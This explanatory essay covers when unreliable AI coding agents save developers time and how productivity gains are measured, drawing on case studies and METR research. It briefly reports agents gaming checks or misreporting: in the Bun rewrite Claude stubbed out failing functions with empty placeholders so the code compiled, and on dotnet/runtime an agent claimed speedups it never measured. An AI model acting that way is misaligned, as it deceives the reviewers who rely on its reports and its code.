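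If the person checks only once, at the end, it can be worth delegating even a step that the model usually gets wrong. In one example from Demirer and colleagues, the model's success rates on three steps are 95%, 30% and 90%. Handling each step separately, in whichever way takes the least human time, takes 35.4 units in total. The person does the first two by hand, because the first takes as long to check as to do and the model is bad at the second. If the model does all three and the person checks only the last, the total falls to 15.6 units, even though about three attempts in four fail.

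A single final check might be enough for the export button, since the developer can click the button and open the spreadsheet no matter how many files the AI changed. If she has to read the code, larger changes take longer to check, so smaller steps look better. Demirer and colleagues' model also assumes that failures are independent, which probably makes restarting look more attractive than it is.

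Experiments with real code show how much a missed mistake can hurt later work. Cuadron and Gupta built 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. They tested ten agents, which completed 95% of requests on average when each request started from correct code. When the agents had to build on their own unchecked work, they completed 51% of the chains, judged by the final state of the code. They completed only 39% without missing a request or breaking an earlier test along the way, close to the 36% that a 95% success rate implies over 20 independent requests.

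Once an outside check had confirmed the agents' code, later requests that built on it succeeded nearly as often as those that built on human code. But uncaught mistakes roughly doubled the failure rate of the next request. When agents were told that a request had failed and given one chance to repair it, chain completion rose to 59%. After a successful repair, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the mistake had never happened. However, the blind repairs also broke some tests that had been passing.

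*EvoCode-Bench* (2026) found an even steeper decline. Agents that started each round from a correct version passed 52–57% of the time in rounds three through eight. When agents carried their own errors forward, the pass rate fell from 46.7% in the first round to 7.7% in the tenth, even with four attempts to choose from.

Dividing the work may also make the individual steps easier. In four experiments on an artificial task, Zhao asked two open models for either a short series of steps or one twice as long. The models were less accurate on the same opening steps when asked for the longer series. Longer input lists seemed to explain much of the difference, and programming tasks might behave differently.

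### Autocomplete as the limiting case

Autocomplete is the extreme case of stepwise checking, since the developer gives no instructions and checks every line or two. If a correct suggestion saves her 20 seconds of typing and every suggestion takes two seconds to read, she breaks even when one in ten is correct. This assumes that she rejects the wrong ones and that reading them doesn't break her concentration.

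Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the code editor Cursor trains its autocomplete model to stay silent when it's likely to be wrong. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected score is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

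so the model does best by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. This is the break-even formula in different units. If typing the code takes one unit of time and reading the suggestion takes a quarter of a unit, accepting saves three quarters and rejecting wastes a quarter.

The 25% threshold is an example, not a measurement of the harm a bad suggestion does, and Cursor's real scoring is more complicated, but the company trained its model on this principle. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Jackson and colleagues also describe a filter in GitHub Copilot that hid any suggestion scoring below 15%, and they guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. Both thresholds are far below the reliability anyone would want from code added without being read.

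### What has to be true

The argument for trying an unreliable model rests on four premises:

1. The developer can detect a failure in much less time than the task would take by hand.
2. She can discard or repair a failure cheaply.
3. She can tell which tasks are worth giving to the model.
4. She can use the time while the model works.

Each of them can fail, and the developer in the main example has only nine minutes per task to lose.

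A manager might reasonably worry most about the premise that developers will detect failures, because they have to spend time checking every attempt, including the successful ones.

Checking is quick when a fault is easy to see, such as a button that does nothing, and slow when the fault appears only in rare cases. Automatic tests take the least effort, but they miss a lot. In its study of merge decisions, METR estimated that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes if passing the tests counted as success, and about 8 minutes if the maintainers had to accept the code. Both figures are rough because the benchmark's issues don't vary much in length.

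A second model can't yet reliably replace the developer in checking code either. Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models to judge finished code, and the models were right 53% of the time. The lenient models accepted 77–95% of the wrong solutions, and the strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. A human check doesn't have to be perfect, though. In a test with two models, wrongly rejecting one correct result in ten lowered chain completion by at most two percentage points.

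In most software projects, a developer can easily discard a bad result by committing her work before the model starts and returning to that commit afterward. Reverting restores the code, but it can't restore a deleted customer database or recall an email. It also helps only if she notices the failure before she builds on it. In the 20-request chains, the agents eventually repaired just 14–33% of the tests that failed.

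Repairing a draft is riskier than discarding it, because she has to understand code she didn't write. If she spends 30 minutes trying to fix a draft, gives up and starts again by hand, the task takes 105 minutes. A developer who finds it hard to abandon a draft could lose time even with a fairly good model.

Choosing tasks well can make a model useful even if its average success rate is below break-even. Suppose the developer has equal numbers of two kinds of task, and the model succeeds on 40% of the first kind and none of the second. Its average success rate is 20%, and if she tries it on everything, she averages 63 minutes per task. If she uses it only for the first kind, her average across all the tasks is 55.5 minutes.

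It is hard for her to know which kind she has. Mollick argues that people can't reliably predict what AI will be good at on complex tasks, and the weak link between length and difficulty for short jobs supports this. Watching the model work may not help much. Srinivasan and colleagues trained several programs to predict from the early part of a run whether it would succeed. The programs did no better than chance at telling successful runs from failed ones on the same issue. Letting the agent continue usually solved more issues, with less compute, than stopping it and starting again. An experienced developer might notice signs that these programs missed, but the study gives her little reason to interrupt a run on a hunch.

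Knowledge of the work itself seems more useful. Anthropic analyzed Claude Code sessions and found that agents do more good work for people who understand the task better. These people can probably also check the result faster, but they would need less time to do the task by hand, which raises the break-even rate.

Autocomplete responds almost at once, so waiting matters little, but an agent may work for many minutes. If the agent takes 20 minutes and the developer sits idle, the average task in the main example takes her 71 minutes instead of 51. If she works on something else and needs five minutes to find her place again, the task takes 56 minutes of her time. METR reported in February 2026 that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time from start to finish a poor measure of the work involved. A task can take 71 minutes from start to finish but only 51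 minutes of the developer's attention, so whether the tool has saved time depends on which one a study measures.

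## What developers do with code they cannot take on trust

Trying an unreliable model first saves time only if developers catch its failures with little effort and give it suitable tasks. Software projects keep records relevant to both, such as which pull requests maintainers merged and how much people changed them before merging. A merge doesn't show how carefully the code was reviewed, because a maintainer can merge a pull request after reading it for an hour or only glancing at it.

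### Accepted, revised or thrown away

When autocomplete was the main tool, companies tracked how often developers accepted its suggestions. Acceptance is easy to count but is a poor measure of checking, since a developer can accept a line just to read it properly, then rewrite it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* therefore reports both that a new autocomplete model had a 12% higher acceptance rate and that developers accepted and kept 20% more characters.

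An autonomous agent returns a whole pull request, which leaves a much fuller record. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, published an account of using GitHub's Copilot coding agent on dotnet/runtime, the open-source project at the core of its .NET programming platform. Between May 2025 and March 2026, maintainers asked the agent for 878 pull requests. They merged 535, closed 253 without merging them and had not yet decided on the other 90. The merge rate among decided pull requests was 67.9%, compared with 87.1% for Microsoft's own developers and 79.7% for outside contributors.

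These rates don't compare the agent with people on the same work, because developers tended to keep the jobs that needed more judgment for themselves. A pull request closed without being merged isn't always a failure. Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who wrote the account, once asked the agent to make a parser reject an odd pattern. The agent had to alter existing tests to make them pass, which showed Toub that the old behavior was deliberate. He dropped the change, and thinks finding this out by hand would have taken him several hours.

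Microsoft could also trace how much revision 529 of the merged pull requests needed once a person had commented.

| Commits after the first human comment | Share of merged agent pull requests |
|---|---|
| None | 29.9% |
| 1–3 | 33.5% |
| 4–10 | 28.4% |
| 11 or more | 8.3% |

Maintainers merged the agent's first version in 158 of the 782 decided pull requests with a usable history, so by that measure the agent one-shot about one in five. Including those merged after revision, maintainers merged more than two thirds.

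People did some of that revision themselves. They added their own commits to 52% of the merged agent pull requests, whereas only 10% of merged human-written ones contained commits from anyone but the author. Pull requests with human commits were merged 86% of the time, compared with 55% for the rest. That gap probably overstates how much human commits help, since maintainers had little reason to fix a pull request they had already decided to reject.

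The team reverted three of the 535 merged changes (0.6%), compared with 0.8% of other merged pull requests. These figures exclude faults that someone fixed with a smaller change or that nobody had found by March.

Results from other projects are harder to interpret. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) cites earlier research in which maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) gathered more than 456,000 agent pull requests from public projects and found substantial differences between the acceptance rates of agents and people. A few busy projects can dominate such a dataset. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) drew 19,403 pull requests from a later version of that dataset, and 57.5% of them came from two projects. An average merge rate for that sample would mostly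 reflect how those two projects treat agents' work.

### How much developers hand over

Toub's habits changed a lot over the ten months. One Saturday in October 2025, he used his phone to assign the agent more than 20 issues in an hour, picking those with a clear problem and a manageable scope. By evening he had reviewed 22 pull requests. In one, the agent had traced a bug through code he didn't know well and fixed it with a single line. He reviewed the fix in five minutes and says finding the bug himself might have taken a day. Another, involving a cryptographic function, went through more than 20 commits before he closed it. He concluded that the agent was excellent at well-specified changes and fairly poor at design.

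From October to March, the agent opened 77% of Toub's pull requests to the project. That figure is based on who wrote the first version, so it overstates how much work he handed over completely. Across the team, 62 of the 529 merged pull requests, or 12%, received no human comments. Nearly all of those were simple, and a person still had to approve each one. For work that needs planning or discussion, Toub prefers an interactive agent on his own machine.

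Practice with the agent seems to have made only a small difference to merge rates. The ten heaviest users had a combined merge rate of 69.2%, compared with 66.1% for the other 60 users. Individual rates ranged from the low 30s to the low 80s, and Microsoft links that variation more to the tasks people assigned than to their experience with the agent. Developers may therefore be able to judge what to delegate without much training, although the data can't show how many suitable tasks they kept for themselves.

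### What makes checking cheap

Toub estimates that a careful review of a fairly complex agent pull request takes at least 30 to 60 minutes. On a flight in January 2026, he started nine pull requests from his phone, which created five to nine hours of reviewing for his team. Three were still open a week later, partly because reviewers hadn't reached them.

Human-written code needs review too. Developers at Google spend about 60 minutes on average taking a change from submission to integration, according to research cited in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026). On a project that reviews everything, using an agent therefore adds less checking than a whole review. It still adds some, because a human author has at least read her own code before a colleague sees it. On dotnet/runtime, the median merged agent pull request received ten comments, compared with seven for human-written ones.

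The shortest change worth giving to the agent probably takes well under four hours by hand. The break-even formula gives nearly four hours if a 45-minute review is entirely extra work and only unrevised merges count as successes, but both assumptions are too harsh on the agent.

Small changes are easier to read, and maintainers merged 80% of changes of up to ten lines, compared with 64% of those of 101 to 500 lines. But the merge rate rose again to 72% for changes of more than a thousand lines, many of which were mechanical. One large pull request removed obsolete settings from 112 files. A change like that is long but follows a single rule, so a reviewer can search for places where the agent failed to apply it. In this case, the agent had searched only part of the project, and Toub had to tell it to search the rest.

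Whether maintainers merged a change depended more on the kind of task than on size. They merged 84.7% of cleanup work but only 54.5% of attempts to make code run faster. The agent sometimes claimed speedups it hadn't measured, and reviewers can't tell whether such a claim is true by reading the code. The team requires measurements for every performance change before merging it, whoever wrote it, and has since taught the agent to request them from an existing benchmarking program.

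Existing tests can catch many faults before anyone reviews the code, provided the agent can run them. In the agent's first weeks on dotnet/runtime, a firewall stopped it from downloading the packages needed to build the project, so it submitted code it had never compiled. The merge rate was 38.1% before the team first changed this setup and 69% afterward. The early sample was small, with only 24 pull requests in May 2025, and the models and the choice of tasks improved later, so the new setup probably explains only part of the increase.

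Even then, the agent couldn't test Windows code because it ran on Linux. A person had to test that code or wait for the project's automatic checks and report any failures to the agent.

Some of the maintainers' standards were unwritten. For example, the project's tests must not depend on the exact wording of an error message, because the message may appear in another language. The agent also tended to expose private parts of the code to test them, which the maintainers avoid because it makes later changes harder. Reviewers saw fewer of these mistakes after the team added its rules to the agent's instructions.

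An agent's tests are weaker evidence than tests that already existed. Toub warns that the agent can write a test that treats a bug as the correct result, so a later fix looks like a mistake. About two thirds of the lines the agent added in merged pull requests were test code.

### Two very large rewrites

Agents rewrote two large programs in 2026, each far too big for anyone to check line by line in the time available. One was Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to port 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. He wanted Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing leaks and crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how he did it. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

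Sumner says that before having Claude rewrite Bun in Rust, he spent about three hours discussing with it how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide and wrote a separate list of how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner read over both documents, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude translated the code, two more looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections.

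Within minutes of the start of the full run, copies of Claude working in the same folder began to interfere with one another's unsaved changes. Later, when Sumner wanted the code to compile, Claude replaced the functions that failed with empty placeholders. Sumner dealt with both problems by changing the instructions and letting the agents redo the work. He spent most of the 11 days watching their output for such problems.

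Bun's existing tests made it possible to check the result. They are written in TypeScript, so they work on either version of the program, and on Linux they make nearly 1.4 million checks. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that none were being skipped. He also read a lot of the Rust code alongside the original, which was easier because the translation was literal.

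The tests still missed some faults. By July, Sumner knew of 19 things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, a difference that is also hard to spot when reading the two versions side by side. In one case, Claude left a placeholder value that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit.

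Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison found evidence of it in his own installation. The port cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner thinks that doing it by hand would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, and that in practice nobody would have done it.

GitHub moved the program that runs Copilot's agents from TypeScript to Rust piece by piece, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. A connecting layer let old and new code run together, so the team could keep issuing releases during the work, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). The team added the new code in 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review.

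Toub led this project too. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) writes that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". GitHub advertised the rewrite as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls this true in a narrow sense. Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the new program to other software. The agents used roughly $120,000 worth of computing.

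The 128 pull requests totaled 800,000 lines, or more than 6,000 lines each on average. Jovanović points out that no human read all of it, so the team must have relied heavily on tests and on choosing which parts to read.

Both rewrites count as assisted completions rather than one-shotting, even though the agents wrote most of the code. At Bun, one person settled the design, tried it on a small sample and corrected the process several times. GitHub's team reviewed the work as it progressed.

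Both projects also started with a working program that showed what the new one should do. So did many of the other recent rewrites listed in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), including Shopify's mobile apps. Most new features, such as the web shop's export button, have no older version to check them against.

### When reviewers stop looking closely

An easy check helps only if someone does it, and some reviewers were already checking less carefully when automation was in place, before coding agents arrived. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) examined projects that had adopted a service that runs tests automatically on every change. In two of them, Pandas and Spark, reviewers then paid less attention to the test code, although a passing run doesn't prove that the tests are good.

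Developers may review agents' code less carefully as they get used to it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews of agent pull requests by 400 repeat reviewers. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and the effort they put into comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The pull requests hadn't become smaller, and approval of human-written ones in the same projects fell over the same period. The study interprets this as habit under a growing workload. The rise tracked each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, so better models are an unlikely explanation. But the reviewers might also have learned which tasks suit an agent, in which case approving more of its work would be reasonable.

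*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after they adopted agents, and compared them with 228 developers in projects without agent activity. After adoption, pull request descriptions were 76.8% longer and developers did slightly more testing, while their coding effort stayed about the same. Longer descriptions aren't strong evidence of care, since AI tools can write them in seconds. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same thing happened in the comparison group, so Awan attributes it to wider changes in software development rather than to agents.

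The two findings are compatible because *Habituation at the Gate* compares agent-written with human-written code in the same projects, while Awan compares developers in projects that use agents with developers elsewhere. Awan's comparison group may also include people who use AI privately, a problem that Demirer and colleagues tried to avoid. If many do, AI could be causing part of the wider trend, and the comparison would not show it.

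Projects are also using software for some of the checking. Automated review has already overtaken human review in projects that adopt agents, according to research cited in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*. This saves reviewers' time, but Cuadron and Gupta's tests suggest that models are still poor judges of finished code. Sumner's reviewing agents caught bugs in the Bun port, including memory errors in code that compiled and looked plausible, but he also had an extensive test suite to find some of what they missed.

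## Speed, volume and value as measures of productivity

How much an unreliable model seems to help depends on how productivity is measured. Suppose the web-shop developer finishes her ten changes in seven hours instead of ten. The shop needs no other changes that week, so she spends the three spare hours getting the model to build a sales dashboard. The dashboard would have taken her twelve hours by hand, and she had never thought it worth the time. The shop's owner finds the dashboard about half as useful as one of the ordinary changes.

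The table compares ten hours of her work with and without the model, using invented numbers.

| Measure | Without the model | With the model | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 500 | 1,500 | +200% |
| Pull requests | 10 | 15 | +50% |
| Features released | 10 | 11 | +10% |
| Time for the ten changes | 10 hours | 7 hours | +43% |
| Time all her work would take by hand | 10 hours | 22 hours | +120% |
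| Value to the owner, in ordinary changes | 10 | 10.5 | +5% |

Lines of code and pull requests measure activity, while released features are final output. The two time rows show speed gains, meaning how much longer a set of tasks would take without AI. The value row shows a value gain, meaning how much more worthwhile work she produces in the same time. If asked in a survey how much faster AI made her, she could honestly answer 43% or 120%, depending on which tasks she had in mind.

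### Counting code and pull requests

AI models often use more lines of code than a person would to do the same thing. METR researcher Kwa (2026) looked at ten developers from METR's randomized trial of early 2025. Their finished pull requests added more lines on issues where they could use AI than on issues where they couldn't, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.22 to 2.57 times as many. Newer models may behave differently.

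*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) used two AI judges to examine why some model-written fixes that solved the issue were longer than the human solution. The judges flagged verbose code, such as needless intermediate variables, in around 60% of these fixes, and changes beyond what the issue required in 50–65%. They flagged overly defensive code, which guards against unlikely errors, in 20–30%.

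Review doesn't reliably remove the excess. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents write more redundant code than people do, meaning code that does the same job as other code but is written differently. Yet reviewers were less negative about agents' pull requests than about human ones. In *TRIM*, Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues (2026) warn that such additions pile up as agents take over more of a project, making it harder to maintain. Some of the extra lines therefore create later work as well as making the line count misleading.

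Managers can see a large increase in code volume without knowing what it is worth. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes an organization whose AI-generated code grew from about four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month, a 45-fold increase. Someone there told the researchers that the tool was "clearly" doing something, but that they had no way to put a price on the lines.

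The measured volume of code also depends on when someone counts it. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, only 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived into users' commits.

Pull requests are even easier to multiply, because nothing fixes their size. An agent that submits the export button as three pull requests instead of one triples the count without giving customers anything more. The count can mislead without AI too. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026), an account of how Microsoft measures productivity, reports that pull requests per developer rose by more than 20% in the first two months of compulsory remote work in 2020, a period when 78% of developers said they felt burned out.

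Such counts can still be useful for narrower purposes, such as giving a reasonable sign that someone has started work, though they are a poor measure of how much that person has done. One group at Microsoft gave new employees trivial pull requests on their first day, purely to meet a target for early contributions. According to Houck and colleagues, this had lasting benefits, because the newcomers had to set up their tools and learn how the team reviewed code.

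### Counting what reaches users

Final output is harder to inflate because someone has to finish and release the work. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) recommends starting with four measures popularized by DORA, a Google research programme: how long a change takes to reach users, how often a team releases, what share of its releases cause failures, and how quickly it recovers from them. Microsoft's main measure of speed is the time from first planning a piece of work to delivering it to customers.

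The amount of activity can differ greatly from the amount of work delivered. O'Reilly cites data from CircleCI, a company that runs automated builds and tests, in which total runs rose by 59% while the median team's throughput on its main branch fell by 7%.

But a team can split releases as easily as pull requests, and it may release features that hardly anyone wants. Splitting can also inflate some measures of quality. Microsoft divides the number of pull requests a team completes by the number of incidents, or service failures, to see whether the team is building faster without breaking more. If agents split the same work into twice as many pull requests, that ratio doubles even though the software fails just as often.

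### Timing a task

Timing a fixed task with and without AI avoids these problems because extra lines and pull requests don't count, but the result applies only to the kind of task timed. Houck and colleagues cite research showing that the average developer spends only about 15% of the day writing new code, or 25–30% including testing and debugging. They warn managers against reading too much into a finding that certain coding tasks took 56% less time. If a tool cut the time spent writing new code by 56% and changed nothing else, it would save a developer about 8% of her day.

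AI also changes which tasks developers choose. In a later METR trial, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks from the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR (2026) therefore expects that the trial understated AI's benefit. In everyday work, people take on tasks because AI makes them quick, so timing those tasks is more likely to overstate AI's value.

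### Old tasks, new tasks and value

In May 2026, METR separated three quantities that people often mix up when they talk about AI's effect on productivity:

- The gain on old tasks is how much longer the tasks from a typical day before AI would take without AI than with it.
- The gain on new tasks is the same comparison for a typical day after AI, including any tasks the person now does by hand.
- The value gain is how much more value a person produces in the same time when free to choose different tasks.

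Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove that under certain assumptions

gain on old tasks ≤ value gain ≤ gain on new tasks

METR gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests. Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't change the time a document takes. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, but now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

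The old tasks were four documents and four pull requests. They took eight hours without AI and would take six with it:

gain on old tasks = 8 / 6 = 1.33, or +33%

The new tasks are four documents and eight pull requests. They take eight hours with AI and would take twelve without it:

gain on new tasks = 12 / 8 = 1.50, or +50%

To find the value gain, someone has to decide how much the work is worth. METR supposes that the value of a day is the square root of documents times pull requests. With that formula, an engineer does best by dividing the time equally, both before and after AI:

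value gain = √(4 × 8) / √(4 × 4) = 5.66 / 4 = 1.41, or +41%

The gain on old tasks understates the gain in value because the engineer can also change the mix of work. If the engineer had to keep producing equal numbers of documents and pull requests, eight hours with AI would yield 5⅓ of each, for a value of 5.33, which is 33% more than before. Shifting toward pull requests, which now take less time, raises the value to 5.66.

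The gain on new tasks is too high because nobody would choose that mix without AI. Given twelve hours and no AI, the engineer would produce six documents and six pull requests, worth 6, rather than four documents and eight pull requests, worth 5.66. The engineer would therefore need only about 11.3 hours without AI to match the value of a day with AI.

Economists had the same problem measuring the cost of living. When the price of beef falls, people buy more of it, so the measured saving depends on whether one prices the old shopping basket or the new one. METR's version uses hours instead of money, and its proof relies on a result that the economist Konüs published in 1924.

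The bounds are far apart when AI speeds up one kind of work much more than another. In METR's more extreme example, a document takes an hour with or without AI, while a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. In ten hours, a developer can produce five documents and one pull request without AI, or five of each with it. The tasks completed without AI would take six hours with it, a gain of 67%. The tasks completed with AI would take thirty hours without it, a gain of 200%. The value of the output rises by 124%, from √5 to 5.

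The speed gains in that example show only that AI raised value by between about 67% and 200%. Narrowing the range requires knowing how easily one kind of work can replace another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is zero, the two kinds of work are useful only in fixed proportions, so the scarcer one limits the result. When it is high, more of one easily makes up for less of the other. METR's square-root formula has an elasticity of 1.

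Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives a formula for the general case. If AI multiplies a person's speed by β on work that took up a share s of their time before AI, and the elasticity is ε, their output grows by a factor of

((1 − s) + s × β^(ε − 1))^(1 / (ε − 1))

At an elasticity of 1, this becomes β^s. The table shows the results for work that takes up 10% of a person's time and that AI makes five times as fast.

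| Elasticity of substitution | Value gain if the 10% was measured before AI | Value gain if the 10% was measured after AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 8.7% |

Studies of how people work today measure how they spend their time after adopting AI. If a person spends 10% of the day on work that AI makes five times as fast, the calculated gain on the tasks they do after adoption is 40%, whatever the elasticity. If the elasticity is 2, the gain in value is only 8.7%, because most of that work replaces other things the person could have done almost as profitably. Cunningham guesses that AI mostly speeds up work of this kind.

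### Cadillac tasks

METR calls a task a Cadillac task if a person does it only because AI has reduced the time it takes. The name comes from a comparison in Cunningham's draft. AI is more like an offer of a Cadillac, an American luxury car, at the price of a Toyota than like a discount on every car. A driver who was happy with the Toyota gains from this offer, but by much less than the old difference in price.

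Cunningham gives the example of an economist who spends five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand. Measured by the new tasks, the economist's daily output doubles. But the economist wasn't spending eight hours a day on literature reviews before, and wouldn't have done so even with an extra eight hours.

Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building apps for personal use when Claude Opus 4.5 could one-shot a working app. Earlier tools had made programming easier, but not enough to make the apps worth the effort. Work that would once have taken months now took minutes. He had built almost no such apps before, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him. When someone goes from almost never doing a task to doing it often, the speedup on the new tasks can exceed the gain in value by any factor.

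Better models could therefore make speed a worse measure of value. Most unimportant projects aren't worth the effort with a model that needs a lot of help, but many become worth trying once a model can finish them alone.

Cadillac tasks still have some value. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Kwa reasons that most people at METR get less than a 25-fold speed-up on such code. If someone spends an hour on a job that would have taken 25 hours by hand, the result should be worth at least an hour of their main work, or 4% of what the time by hand suggests. This assumes that people spend their time sensibly, but Kwa suspects that they sometimes write code with AI because it is fun.

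### When the ordering fails

The proof assumes that people divide their time to produce as much value as possible, and that they know how much AI speeds up each task. The engineer in METR's example might instead get too enthusiastic about pull requests and spend seven of the eight hours on them. The engineer then produces one document and fourteen pull requests, with a value of √14, or 3.74. The gain on new tasks is now 88%, but the day's output is worth 6% less than before AI.

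The opposite mistake can make the gain on new tasks smaller than the gain on old ones. If the engineer wrongly believes that AI helps most with documents and spends seven hours on them, the engineer produces seven documents and two pull requests. Without AI, this work would take nine hours instead of eight, so the gain on new tasks is 12.5%, compared with 33% on old tasks.

The proof also assumes that doubling every kind of work doubles its value, which fails in the web-shop developer's week. Her gain on old tasks was 43%, but her value gain was only 5%, even though she made no mistake. She had run out of useful changes to make, and nothing else she could do in the spare three hours was worth as much. This may be less of a problem for the many teams that have long lists of unfinished work.

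METR mentions other reasons why the ordering might fail in practice. Someone may use AI for a task that it slows down, for example to learn how to use it. It is also unclear what counts as one task. METR discusses a 2025 estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found regular use of Claude in groups of tasks that make up 11% of work, weighted by wages, and estimated that Claude cut the time for the requests they saw by 80%. METR objects that people bring Claude the translations and memos that it handles well, so the fivefold speed-up may not apply to other translations and memos in the same group.

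### Savings estimated from transcripts

METR has tried to measure the speed gain directly from records of its own staff's work. It collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven technical employees produced in January 2026, then divided the time the work would have taken without AI by the time people actually spent on it. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

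GPT-4o first shortened each transcript, leaving the code changes intact. GPT-5 then judged which requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful results without AI. It was instructed to give no credit for work the user had rejected or abandoned, for setting up agents, or for fixing trivial bugs the agent had introduced.

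These exclusions remove much of the activity that inflates counts of code, but the judge had to infer success from the conversation. If a user moved on without complaining, it counted the request as successful. A fault that nobody noticed would therefore raise the estimated saving. The judge also tended to assume success when a user left a session.

METR checked 34 of the judge's time estimates against human ones. Four employees had estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one had estimated another eight from the resulting pull requests and issues. The judge's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the human ones, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. That is accurate enough to distinguish a tenfold saving from none, but not a twofold saving from a fourfold one. In most cases, the judge's estimate was longer than the human one.

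METR measured time with AI by adding up every ten-minute period in which a person typed at least one message. This probably misses some of the time spent checking the AI's work. A developer who reads a large change for half an hour without typing anything to the agent adds little or nothing to the total, although that reading is part of the time it takes to use the agent. The method can also overcount, because a single short message counts as ten minutes.

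METR treats the results as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain, because the judge tends to overestimate and because people use Claude Code for the tasks it suits and spend the rest of the day on other things. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings is 2.5 times as fast overall. Some of the work was also low-value. In the eight transcripts judged from pull requests, the employee wouldn't have done about 3.5 of the eight pieces of work without AI, and those pieces accounted for 47% of the estimated time. Anthropic's survey of its own staff had found that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened otherwise.

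The largest savings went to people who ran several agents at once.

| Employee | Average number of main agents running | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Estimated time saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.3 | 11.6× |
| B | 1.52 | 4.1 | 6.3× |
| C | 1.40 | 3.9 | 5.1× |
| D | 1.17 | 2.0 | 3.9× |
| E | 1.19 | 3.0 | 3.3× |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 3.2× |
| G | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.1× |

Employee A writes detailed plans and instructions for checking the result, which sometimes lets an agent work alone for one to three hours or more. Meanwhile, A starts other agents, often with more than ten sessions open at a time. The method counts each ten-minute period once, however many sessions a person is using, so running agents in parallel increases the time saving. Trials that make developers finish one task at a time can't capture this benefit.

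With only seven people, METR can't tell whether running more agents caused the larger savings. Extra agents may also go to less important work. In one session with an estimated time saving of 196 times, A used two messages to ask an agent to evaluate 23 software tools. The judge thought this would take a person 13 hours. Few people would spend that long on it by hand, so it may well have been a Cadillac task.

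METR also asked several employees at the end of the day or the next morning how much faster Claude Code had made that day's work. Every answer was below the judge's estimate for that person. This is unusual, because people more often overestimate how much AI helps them.

### What technical workers report

Even when a transcript shows what someone did, it seldom shows how much the work mattered. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students, and asked them separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the medians on three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times.

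In one of these questions, METR asked respondents how long they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. In another, it asked how many copies of themselves, equally skilled but without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. METR told respondents to count whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable", so that a quickly built dashboard would count only as much as it was worth.

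If people do many Cadillac tasks, we would expect this difference between speed and value. METR had expected a larger one. If someone spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken thirty times as long by hand, that alone makes the whole week look 3.9 times as fast. Respondents might have been thinking of their old tasks when they answered the speed question, which would make the difference smaller.

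There are several reasons to doubt the figures themselves:

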